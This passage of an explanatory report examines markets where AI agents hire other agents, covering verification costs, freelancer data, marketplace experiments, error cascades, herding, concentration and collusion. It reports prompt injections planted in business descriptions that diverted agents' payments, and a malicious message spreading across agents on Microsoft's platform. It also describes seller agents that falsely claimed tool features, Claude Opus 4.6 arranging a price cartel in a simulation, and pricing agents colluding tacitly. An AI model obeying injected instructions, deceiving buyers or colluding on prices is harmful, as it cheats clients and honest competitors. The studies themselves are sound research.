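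Some work will probably stay inside firms. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that firms' boundaries will shrink unevenly, because complex company records and the cost of switching systems tie some tasks together. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a California Management Review analysis that warns of an "Illusion of Efficiency", in which adding agents creates new coordination failures.

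The most important objection is the cost of checking the work. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. They note that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Longer and riskier jobs are harder to check. They use the name "Runaway Risk Zone" for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The Polish manual belongs there if the only reliable check is a person who reads Polish. They argue that hiring a second agent as the checker may not solve the problem, because AI systems can share blind spots.

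Their model also explains why a firm might knowingly check too little. The firm chooses its checking budget B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L,

where C(B) is what the checking costs, L is the amount of work it gives to agents, s(B) is the share of that work it can verify and τ measures how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people want. The remaining term, ℓ, is how much of the resulting harm the firm itself has to pay for. As ℓ approaches zero, the best budget falls to the minimum. In the pump firm's example, if customers bore $80 of the $100 loss, the firm would count only $20. It would then hire the stranger even if the chance of an undetected fault were nearly 12%, five times the limit that takes the whole loss into account.

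This is a theory, and it assumes that verification depends on people, which is too strong an assumption for some kinds of work. Tomašev and colleagues point to mathematical proofs and formally verified code, where software can check the result and the client hardly needs to trust the supplier. For high-stakes jobs in critical fields, though, they expect that monitoring an AI agent could cost so much that a human would be cheaper. Buying from strangers therefore makes most sense when a wrong answer is easy to spot or does little damage.

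A firm may also have to defend what it buys. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) observes that AI-supported work can become an action of the organisation that uses it, and that someone must be able to justify it. If a customer is hurt by an error on page 31, the pump firm will have to explain how it checked the translation, but a supplier it hired once for $2 may hold the evidence.

### Who would keep the savings?

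In the invented example, the firm saves $6 of computing. It pays $2 to the translation agent's operator, $1.50 to the checking agent's operator and $0.10 for the search. If 1% of translations have an undetected fault, the firm also loses $1 on average, so it is $1.40 better off.

The translation agent's operator might not keep much of its $2. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to have less pricing power than human intermediaries, because good agents can be copied and so will not be as scarce as good people. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of computing, most of the money will go to whoever sells the computing or the model, and clients will benefit from the low price. Prices could stay higher where extra computing produces noticeably better work.

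Better verification would intensify this competition. Chiu and colleagues suggest that if clients could verify work perfectly and for free, reputation would no longer matter and suppliers would compete on price alone. A supplier that has spent years earning good ratings would lose its advantage over a newcomer.

Catalini and colleagues expect the profit to move to companies that can guarantee a result. The pump firm would pay up to $5.90 for a translation if the supplier promised to cover any loss, because the firm could then skip the check and ignore the risk. If 1% of the supplier's translations were faulty, the guarantee would cost the supplier about $1 per job. The supplier could then make far more profit than at a $2 price, but only if it knows its fault rate and has the money to pay claims.

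A marketplace could also take a share of the gains, through fees or by influencing what clients buy. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring from agents that a platform provides. A platform's own agent may be more convenient and better connected to the platform's data, but it can steer the client towards offers that profit the platform. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that lower transaction costs do not determine who gets the gains.

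### What falling prices mean for people who sell the same work

So far, the effects on human freelancers have come mainly from chatbots, since few agents hire other agents. In the most thorough study, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings became 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better predictor. So clients gave less weight to skill and more to price, as would be expected in a market of interchangeable agents.

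Small jobs have declined most. Upwork's management told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The article also cites the data firm Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million job postings from 2025, in which translation postings were down 20% and writing postings 32%. AI may not be the only cause, since postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories.

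Huxiu's explanation is that clients now do many of these jobs themselves with ChatGPT or a similar tool. If that is right, cheap AI has at first led clients to do small jobs themselves instead of hiring someone, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument for smaller firms. A large market for hired agents would depend on clients outsourcing this work again instead of using their own software.

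Work that involves AI has grown, but the evidence on how well it pays conflicts. Huxiu reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork published in November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours on AI-related projects. The two sources may cover different kinds of project, and OpenAI and Upwork both have an interest in showing that freelancers can prosper alongside AI.

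Agents that hire one another would put more downward pressure on pay. At the average rate in the Remote Labor Index, $2 for a translation pays for about five and a half minutes of a person's time, so a human translator cannot match that price by being more efficient. Catalini and colleagues predict that pay for any task with a measurable result will fall towards the cost of computing, however much training a person needs to do it. Chiu and colleagues point out that total spending on work could still rise, because cheap labour makes new jobs worthwhile. The pump firm, for example, might have its manual translated into twenty languages instead of one. Translators would benefit only if some of that spending went to services that agents could not supply as cheaply, such as a check by someone who takes responsibility for the result.

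But people learn to do such checks by doing simpler work first. Huxiu reports that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. In what Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop", fewer people gain the experience to judge an agent's work as beginners' jobs disappear, and checking becomes more expensive.

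## What goes wrong as markets and chains of hiring grow?

In the most detailed test so far of whether more choice helps, agents made worse purchases when they had more suppliers to choose from. A marketplace with a hundred translation agents might therefore serve the pump firm worse than one with three, even though the best of the hundred is probably better than the best of the three and software doesn't get tired of reading descriptions.

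### More suppliers to choose from

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft and Arizona State University. Each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent. The assistant searches a catalogue, asks businesses about prices and extras, receives proposals and pays for the one it prefers. In the larger version, 100 customers deal with 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items plus one or two extras, such as parking or live music.

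The customer's benefit from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and V is what the order is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Suppose a meal costs $15 on average, so that it is worth $30 to a customer who also needs parking. Buying it for $13 from a restaurant with parking yields a benefit of $17. Without parking, the customer loses the full $13. Consumer welfare is the sum of these amounts over all completed purchases.

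The stronger models came close to the highest possible welfare when the assistants started with a list of the three best-matching businesses. Most did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the commercial models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items.

In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. Welfare fell by 4.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it could do. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred, but according to a blog post on the same work, its welfare score still fell from 1,700 to 1,350.

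Contacting everyone also costs money. If each conversation cost the pump firm's agent two cents, asking a hundred translators would cost $2, most of the $2.40 that hiring was supposed to save.

One likely reason for the decline is that agents take the first acceptable offer. A longer list contains more unsuitable businesses, so the first proposal is more likely to be a bad one. In a separate test, assistants chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, larger than that from any other competitive factor they measured. A translation supplier in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by improving its translations.

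That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The published percentages move in steps of 6.7 points, which suggests about 15 choices per model. Another test, of list order, used three identical businesses. If the proposals in the speed test were also identical, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. The speed test would then show that agents don't wait for other offers, but not how much they would lose by not waiting.

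### Do newer models choose better?

These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the first-offer test with 2026 models. Several newer studies test a related weakness, choosing by position in a list.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models, including GPT-5.4, thousands of choices between New York hotels, showing each pair in both orders. Five small models took the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features to some degree, although one of them still picked the first hotel about 81% of the time. The stronger models weighed price and quality more consistently. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shopping agents were strongly biased towards the first option, and in *Advertising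 to Agents* (2026) the order of identical tool listings shifted agents' choices by about 72 percentage points.

These results are consistent if agents choose by position when the descriptions give them no other reason to choose. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Toolflation*. They took ten real tools that all claimed to supply Amazon data, ran each on 360 questions and recorded which ones could answer. Agents using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then picked a tool for each question from the descriptions alone. With the vendors' original descriptions, the agents picked a tool that worked 88% to 89% of the time. Choosing at random would have worked 28% of the time.

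Next, the researchers let seller agents rewrite the descriptions over 19 rounds, told only to get chosen more often. Buyers did about as well as before with four of the five seller models. The fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, claimed features that its tools didn't have and copied the wording of popular rivals until the descriptions looked alike. In the Amazon market and a similar one for Instagram data, buyers then took whichever tool came first for 61% to 79% of questions. Their success rate in the Amazon market fell to about 30%.

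A current model can choose well among ten suppliers if their descriptions are honest. Honesty is harder to guarantee on a longer list, because even a few sellers who exaggerate give the others a reason to do the same. A longer list also makes the client more dependent on whoever picks the shortlist. A marketplace could stop rewarding the fastest bidders by collecting bids until a deadline and showing them in random order, provided the client's agent had a better basis for choosing than that order.

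### Sales tricks and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some invented awards, such as a mention in the Michelin guide, or claimed 50,000 satisfied customers. Others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two kinds of prompt injection went further. One posed as a system instruction to choose a particular restaurant, and the other as an emergency alert that its competitors were under investigation.

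Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the fake emergency, which diverted some payments from honest businesses. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the cheat after a prompt injection, and the fake awards and reviews also misled the two open models. The paper groups GPT-4.1 with the resistant models, but Microsoft's blog post describes it as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

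Agents that resist familiar tricks may still fall for strange ones. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a market with one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans, which it valued at $4 each and the buyer valued at $8 each, so any price in between benefited both. In 1,000 ordinary negotiations between copies of GPT-5, every deal benefited both sides. The researchers then generated about 30,000 bargaining tactics from Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects. In one, the buyer cites a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that caps the price at $2. Faced with such tactics, some sellers accepted a loss. The researchers add that a companion study found a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.4.

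### Errors in a long chain

Suppose a job passes through n steps, perhaps with a different agent at each, and each step goes wrong with probability e. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, the whole job is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With 20 steps that are each right 98% of the time, that is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one job in three goes wrong even though every agent has a good record.

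Checking each step before passing the work on helps a great deal. If a check catches a share c of the errors and someone then fixes them, the chance becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))^n.

If a check after each of a job's 20 steps catches nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the whole job is right 96% of the time. But the client, or someone in the chain, has to pay for the 20 checks.

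Errors are independent if an error at one step doesn't make errors at other steps more likely. That assumption is doubtful when many agents run the same model. A model that misreads a pressure table when translating it may misread the same table when checking it. Suppose the checker misses half of the translator's errors because it has the same blind spots, and catches nine in ten of the rest. It then catches only 45% of the errors overall, and the 20-step job is right 80% of the time instead of 96%.

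Correlated errors can make a single chain more reliable. If all 20 agents failed only on the same 2% of jobs, 98% of jobs would come out right, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. The danger is greater across the whole market. Suppose 1,000 firms each order a manual every day. If suppliers err independently in 2% of cases, about 20 manuals a day have faults, and a marketplace can budget for the refunds. If all the suppliers run the same model, and bad updates make it fail on 2% of days, all 1,000 manuals are faulty on those days and none are on the others. The average is still 20 a day, but 1,000 refunds at once could bankrupt anyone who had promised them.

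How often real agents fail together is still largely unknown. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) argues that agents' choices are likely to be more alike than people's, because leading models share much of their training data, have similar designs and go through related training to shape their behaviour. It cites early evidence that AI shoppers concentrate on a few products. Similar tastes make similar mistakes plausible, but this evidence doesn't measure how often agents make the same mistakes. The pump firm can't easily protect itself by choosing a checker that runs a different model, because A2A hides which model a supplier uses.

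### When does adding agents help?

The best experiments on this question use teams with a single owner. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers. In the second, an orchestrating agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents discussed the task among themselves, and the fourth combined discussion with an orchestrator. The researchers tested 260 combinations of team, task and model, with the same tools and total computing budget. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

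| Type of task | Change in success compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Running commands on a computer | −19% with an orchestrator, +2% with separate agents |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Teams of agents did better than a single agent at financial analysis because they could read news, company filings and other material at the same time. They did worse at planning because each step depended on the one before. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and spent much of its budget on messages.

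Adding agents also tended to reduce success on tasks that a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, fewer jobs will be worth splitting among agents as models improve. The pattern is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in teams of separate agents, compared with 4.4 times in teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra computing that coordination failures cause, and are easy to misread as failure rates. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. On both measures, teams did better when an orchestrator checked the work before combining it.

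A later study of teams of agents that build apps, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose. Total token use grew with every agent added, so a smaller team may cost less.

Chains of hired agents could do worse or better than these teams. Hired agents have reasons to save effort, and hiring them adds transaction costs that a company largely avoids by using its own sub-agents. But Kim and colleagues gave all their agents the same tools, while a client usually hires a stranger for something the client lacks. A chain of specialists with private data might therefore succeed where a team of near-identical agents failed. Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of hired chains and single agents.

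### What gets lost along the chain

Each agent in a chain has only the information the previous one gives it. Kim and colleagues point out that a team has to compress its shared context into short messages, losing information each time. Suppose the translation agent hires another agent to translate a list of 300 technical terms and sends the list without the manual. The second agent translates "nut" as the food instead of the metal fastener. Its answer is correct Polish and meets the request, but nobody told it that the office manager wanted a manual customers can use safely.

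Limits can disappear in the same way. The manager might have told the firm's agent to keep the design of an unreleased pump confidential. If the agent passes this instruction to the translator, but the translator doesn't pass it to the agent it hires, that last agent can store the drawings without breaking any instruction it was given.

Less money also reaches the agent doing the work when each agent in the chain takes a cut. If a client pays $30 for a job and three agents in a row each keep 30% of what they receive, a fourth agent does the job for $10.29. It has less to spend on computing than the client would expect from the price.

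When a customer finds the wrong word, every party can blame another. The agent that translated the list can say it received no context, the translation agent can say it bought the terms in good faith, and the firm's agent can say it paid for a check. The pump firm may not even know that the fourth agent exists, since A2A shows it only the supplier it hired. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a related problem on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Information could pass through several agents that didn't know its origin, which made an attack hard to trace from any one agent's records.

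For now this is mostly a risk for the future, since the public payment records show little sign of delegation chains.

### Trade at machine speed

A person who hires a translator has time to notice a problem, but two AI agents can agree on a price, exchange files and pay within seconds, and thousands of others can react before anyone looks. Tomašev and colleagues ask in their paper on virtual economies how far a failure among such agents could spread.

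"Virtual Agent Economies" classifies agent economies by how they originate and how permeable they are to the wider economy. An economy can be intentional, designed for a purpose, or it can emerge by accident as companies adopt agents. The paper predicts that, without a change of course, the agent economy will be large, accidental and highly permeable. No single company can prevent this, because permeability results from everyone's combined choices.

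One proposal from Tomašev and colleagues is a separate currency for agents, with rules for exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a collapse in agents' prices would do less damage to the wider economy. They accept that the protection would be partial, because a completely sealed-off economy would be useless. A separate currency also can't stop errors in agents' work from reaching people outside the agent economy. If a translation contains the wrong pressure limit, the error reaches customers in the printed manual.

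Tomašev and colleagues fear that a crash in a permeable agent economy could spill over into the real one. Their example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. They cite the view that automated trading programs triggered it. In such a crash, falling prices cause programs to sell, and their sales push prices down further. Tomašev and colleagues also predict "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents bargain ever faster to get better terms for their users.

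The comparison holds in some respects, because share-trading programs and agents that hire one another both act faster than people can supervise them and may respond in the same way to the same signal. But a market for work lacks much of what makes a share crash possible. Every share in a company is the same, has one public price and can be sold again a second later. The pump firm can't resell its Polish manual, so it has no reason to panic when translations get cheaper. It would probably order more of them, which would slow the fall in price. Share traders may also have to sell when prices drop because they have borrowed money, but a client that pays from a fixed budget isn't forced to sell anything.

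A sudden failure in a market for agents' work would probably look more like a power cut than a share crash. If one company's model went offline, all the suppliers that depended on it would stop at once, and so would the chains of agents that relied on those suppliers. If a large client failed to pay, the supplier it owed might be unable to pay its own suppliers. Computing power would be the closest parallel to shares, because every agent needs it and its price could jump if thousands of agents bid for it at the same time.

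Today's trading volumes are too small for a crash in agents' prices to affect other markets. Even with fictitious payments included, x402 trade on Base averaged about $158,000 a day, while US stock exchanges handle hundreds of billions of dollars a day. An agent's work can still do harm out of proportion to its price, as when a $2 translation leads to a $1,000 claim.

### Experiments on cascades

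In 2026 several groups tested how errors and fashions spread among agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes the experiment closest to the flash crash. It simulates a share market in which agents make decisions as language models did in earlier measurements. Agents that sold after reading one fake headline were enough to start a crash. This supports the fear about share trading, where everyone watches the same price, but is weaker evidence about hiring.

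*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study of popularity, is more relevant to marketplaces. The researchers asked 168,480 agents, running on 13 models, to recommend songs from a list of 48. The agents read titles and lyrics written for the experiment. Some saw no one else's choices, while others saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the songs listed either in random order or with the most popular first. The researchers ran eight separate copies of each popularity condition to see whether the same songs would be the most popular every time.

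Hashemi and colleagues found that when AI agents chose songs from a list sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who chose alone. This held for all 13 models. The agents' choices moved away from independent judgement about four times as far as people's had in a similar experiment with music downloads, and about nine times as far when the popularity counts appeared in random order. The comparison is loose because the people listened to real songs. The agents were also less able than people to correct an early mistake. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted.

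A marketplace that lists its busiest translators first would create the same feedback. An agent that got a few early jobs by luck, or by hiring itself, could stay at the top for a long time. The effect might be weaker than with songs, because clients can discover that a translation is wrong and rate it poorly, whereas the quality of a song is a matter of taste.

Errors can spread further as agents gain connections, even when each agent behaves sensibly. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), agents running Grok 4.3 received a correct report of their own and a false one from another agent, each with a reliability label. They adopted the false report only when it was labelled more reliable than their own, which happened in a third of cases because of how the researchers had set the labels. The first false report misled an average of 0.67 agents with two neighbours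 and 1.67 with five, although each agent was no more likely to adopt it.

Testing agents one at a time can miss this. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied when agents share a post that their contacts have already shared. Whether an agent shared the post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as on what fraction of them had shared it. Predictions of how posts would spread were wrong when they ignored the number of contacts, but measurements that included it predicted the spread well, including the points at which a post suddenly began to spread widely.

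On Microsoft Research's live platform, one malicious message spread to every agent in a small test group. Each agent passed it on as instructed, and it circulated for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls billed to the agents' principals. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limit.

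## Would a few agents or companies dominate?

A few companies could control a market even if it has thousands of AI agents for hire. Power could concentrate among the suppliers that win the jobs, the companies whose models run those suppliers, or the companies that control listings, identity and payment. The evidence is strongest for control over access, because banks and online shops are already blocking other companies' agents. The evidence on suppliers and models comes mostly from small experiments.

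### Suppliers that never run out of time

When a good human translator is fully booked, clients have to go to someone else, which is how many newcomers get their first jobs. An agent that its operator can copy is never fully booked, so the best-rated one can accept every job it is offered. Each job adds to its record, which makes the next client more likely to choose it. An operator that can afford fast computing may also reply first, which helps because agents tend to take the first acceptable offer.

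Chiu and colleagues tested this effect in AI-Work, their simulated job market. In place of language models, they used 100 simple programs that acted at random, and they combined the results of 20 runs. When agents could take many jobs at once, those with the best reputations won a disproportionate share. With only one type of job, a single agent could dominate the market.

More variety in jobs made the market more equal. The Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. A coefficient of 0.70 is equivalent to 30 of the 100 agents sharing all the work equally while the other 70 get none, and 0.24 is equivalent to 76 agents sharing it. Variety helped because AI-Work rates each skill separately, so a high rating for translation doesn't help an agent get bookkeeping jobs. The programs acted at random, so the concentration came from the market's rules rather than from clever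 strategy.

Those rules also determine how hard it is for a newcomer to break in. In this experiment, an agent's rating was

R = (r + a) / (r + s + 1),

where r adds up the quality of its past jobs, s adds up how far each fell short of perfect, and a is the rating that a newcomer starts with. After each job, the older evidence loses 15% of its weight. Suppose a newcomer starts at 0.5 and competes with an established agent, and both deliver work of quality 0.9. The established agent's rating levels off at about 0.85. Under AI-Work's usual formula for ranking bids, the newcomer has to charge less than 45% of its rival's price to win a first job. For the second job the limit is 75%, and for the third it is 85%.

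An operator with some savings could afford that. In AI-Work, a longer record soon stops raising an agent's rating. By contrast, a marketplace that ranked agents by the number of jobs completed would give the leader a growing advantage.

AI-Work counts agents, not their owners, which is the more serious weakness of separate ratings. One company could install a different skill in each of 64 agents and become the top supplier of every type of work. The Gini coefficient for agents would stay low even though most of the money went to that company.

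### Does the side with the better model win?

Even a market with many independent suppliers could depend on a few companies for its models. The power this gives them depends partly on how much a better model is worth to its users. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this value with real goods, using models that Anthropic sells.

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without asking the employees for approval.

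Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees met afterward to exchange the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total. The four markets together produced 782 deals.

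People did better with Opus, the stronger model, than with Haiku. In the mixed markets, they made about two more deals with Opus, and the average across all four markets was between five and six deals per person. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

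The participants mostly didn't notice. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 was the balanced middle. They also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Chance could easily produce that split, but with so few people the test could also have missed a real preference.

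The exact dollar amounts are weak evidence of what would happen in other markets. The traders were volunteers from one company who sold second-hand goods to colleagues for small sums, and none of them hired an agent to do any work. They may have overlooked $3 on a box of books, whereas a firm that bought thousands of translations a year could compare prices in its accounts. Anthropic also acknowledges that the price gap may be overstated if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

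Still, the results suggest how bargaining could benefit the companies that sell models. If only the seller upgrades to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. If the buyer then upgrades too, the price falls by $2.45, almost to where it started. Both sides now pay for the more expensive model, and neither can go back to the cheaper one without risking a worse deal.

This may hold even if models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, as von Thun (2026) argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*. Any model that translates well enough can handle the pump firm's manual, but success in a negotiation depends on being better than the other side.

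### Many suppliers, few models

Suppose 200 firms each offer a translation agent, and 150 of the agents run on the same company's model. The market looks competitive by the suppliers' market shares, but the model company can raise costs for 150 of them overnight or change what its terms allow them to do. It can also launch its own translation agent and undercut them, because its agent wouldn't have to pay the profit margin it charges them on every page. The pump firm wouldn't see this dependence, because A2A hides it.

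The suppliers' main protection is the ability to switch models. If another model translates equally well and moving to it takes a day, the model company can't charge much more than its rivals. A supplier whose instructions and tests all depend on one model's behavior can't switch as easily. A shared model could also affect the prices that supposedly independent suppliers set.

### How pricing agents can collude

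Suppose two translation agents each spend $2 on computing per job, charge $10 and share 1,000 jobs a day equally. Each earns $4,000 a day. If one cuts its price to $9, it gets all the jobs and earns $7,000 a day. But if its rival responds and the price settles at $3, each earns only $500 a day from then on. An agent that cares about future profit will leave its price at $10. Economists call this tacit collusion: sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to retaliate against a cut.

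In this example, keeping the price high pays off if a seller values tomorrow's profit at 46% or more of today's. With ten sellers the threshold rises to 90%, because each has less to lose and more to gain from cutting its price. People can be too impatient for this, but agents can change their prices every minute, and profit a minute from now is worth almost exactly as much as profit now. A large group would find it harder to settle on the same high price without discussing it than to be patient enough to keep it.

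Programs can learn to keep prices high by trial and error. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs compete on price, starting with no knowledge of the market. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs charged more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

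Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set the prices of competing firms for 300 rounds. Each agent could see past prices and its own profits, and leave notes for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level. A small change in wording had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the instructions included a warning against anything that would undermine profitability than when they included a reminder that a lower price sells more. With the first wording, the agents' notes showed more concern about starting a price war.

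Agents can also collude by dividing up the market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin et al., 2025) found that agents selling several products could end up each concentrating on their own product and leaving the rest to rivals. This weakens the argument that variety prevents dominance. If one translation agent handles only Polish and another only Czech, they may be specialising in what they do best or avoiding each other to keep prices high, and the Gini coefficient would be the same in both cases.

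Some agents collude openly. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to agree on common prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to make money, but nobody had suggested a cartel. Supplier agents that can exchange messages over A2A could do the same.

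Newer work suggests that such collusion is often fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by Keppo and colleagues, reports experiments with openly downloadable models in which two similar agents charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent was less patient than the other, and to 7% when one had less data. Adding more competitors also broke up the collusion, but using models of different sizes did not, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices. A market in which every supplier ran the same model with similar instructions and data would lack some of the differences that lowered prices in these experiments.

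The results from AI-Work point the same way. Chiu and colleagues let agents see the previous winning prices, which in theory makes it easier to catch a rival undercutting, but bids fell. A likely reason is that many bidders were competing for individual jobs. The danger therefore seems greatest in narrow specialities with two or three suppliers, which could emerge if a market is divided into many skills.

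There is no comparable evidence yet from live markets for agents' work. The nearest real-world case involves older pricing software. Assad and colleagues found that where two petrol stations competed in a German town or neighbourhood, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

### Who controls access?

A supplier can compete on price and quality only if the client's agent can find and pay it. *When Agents Become the Customer*, an essay by Alphabet's venture capital firm GV, predicts that most people will rely on one general-purpose agent, which will hire specialists behind the scenes. That agent would then choose among suppliers, and the client would never see a list of them.

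Whoever runs that agent would have great influence over who gets work. Several large companies already offer one, including Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot. Von Thun argues that such an agent is much harder to leave than a chatbot, because it knows its user's preferences and has access to their email, calendar and bank. Google can bundle its agent with Search and Android, and Meta can bundle Muse with WhatsApp. Von Thun warns that the winners could charge other businesses unreasonable commissions. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, also warns of monopoly or oligopoly. The two articles aren't independent evidence, since both draw on work by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power.

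Companies are also competing over the directories in which agents find one another. In June 2026, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and others backed a standard called Agentic Resource Discovery. It lets an employee who gives a task to one application, such as Copilot or Gemini, reach every AI service that supports the standard. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the first backers. An analysis by The Information attributes this to a conflict of strategy, because each of the two wants its own product to be the place where work begins (reported in 李, *谷歌微软联手推新协议，传统科技巨头借标准战围堵Anthropic和OpenAI*).

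A company that processes payments could also control access to the market. Coinbase's facilitator handles most x402 payments on Base, so a higher fee or a refusal to serve certain sellers would affect many of them. But sellers can use other facilitators, so Coinbase has less control than a company that holds the customer's bank account.

In October 2026 several large US banks showed how much control an account provider has. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reported in Fortune that JPMorgan Chase was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the agents were too risky for clients and the bank. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes similar blocks at Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab. Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at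 their own risk. Where agents are blocked, customers can still share some account data with approved services, but those services can't move money.

The banks have a real security problem. When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank can't distinguish it from the customer and so can't tell whether the customer wanted a particular transfer. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* relays reports that some agents had tried to do more than their users asked, but says there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

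They also have a lot of money at stake. An agent could automatically move idle cash from a current account, which pays 0.1% interest on average in the US, to one that pays 3.3% or more. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, that paying 3% on the $1.6 trillion of deposits that earn no interest at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would cost about $47 billion a year, almost half of the three banks' combined earnings.

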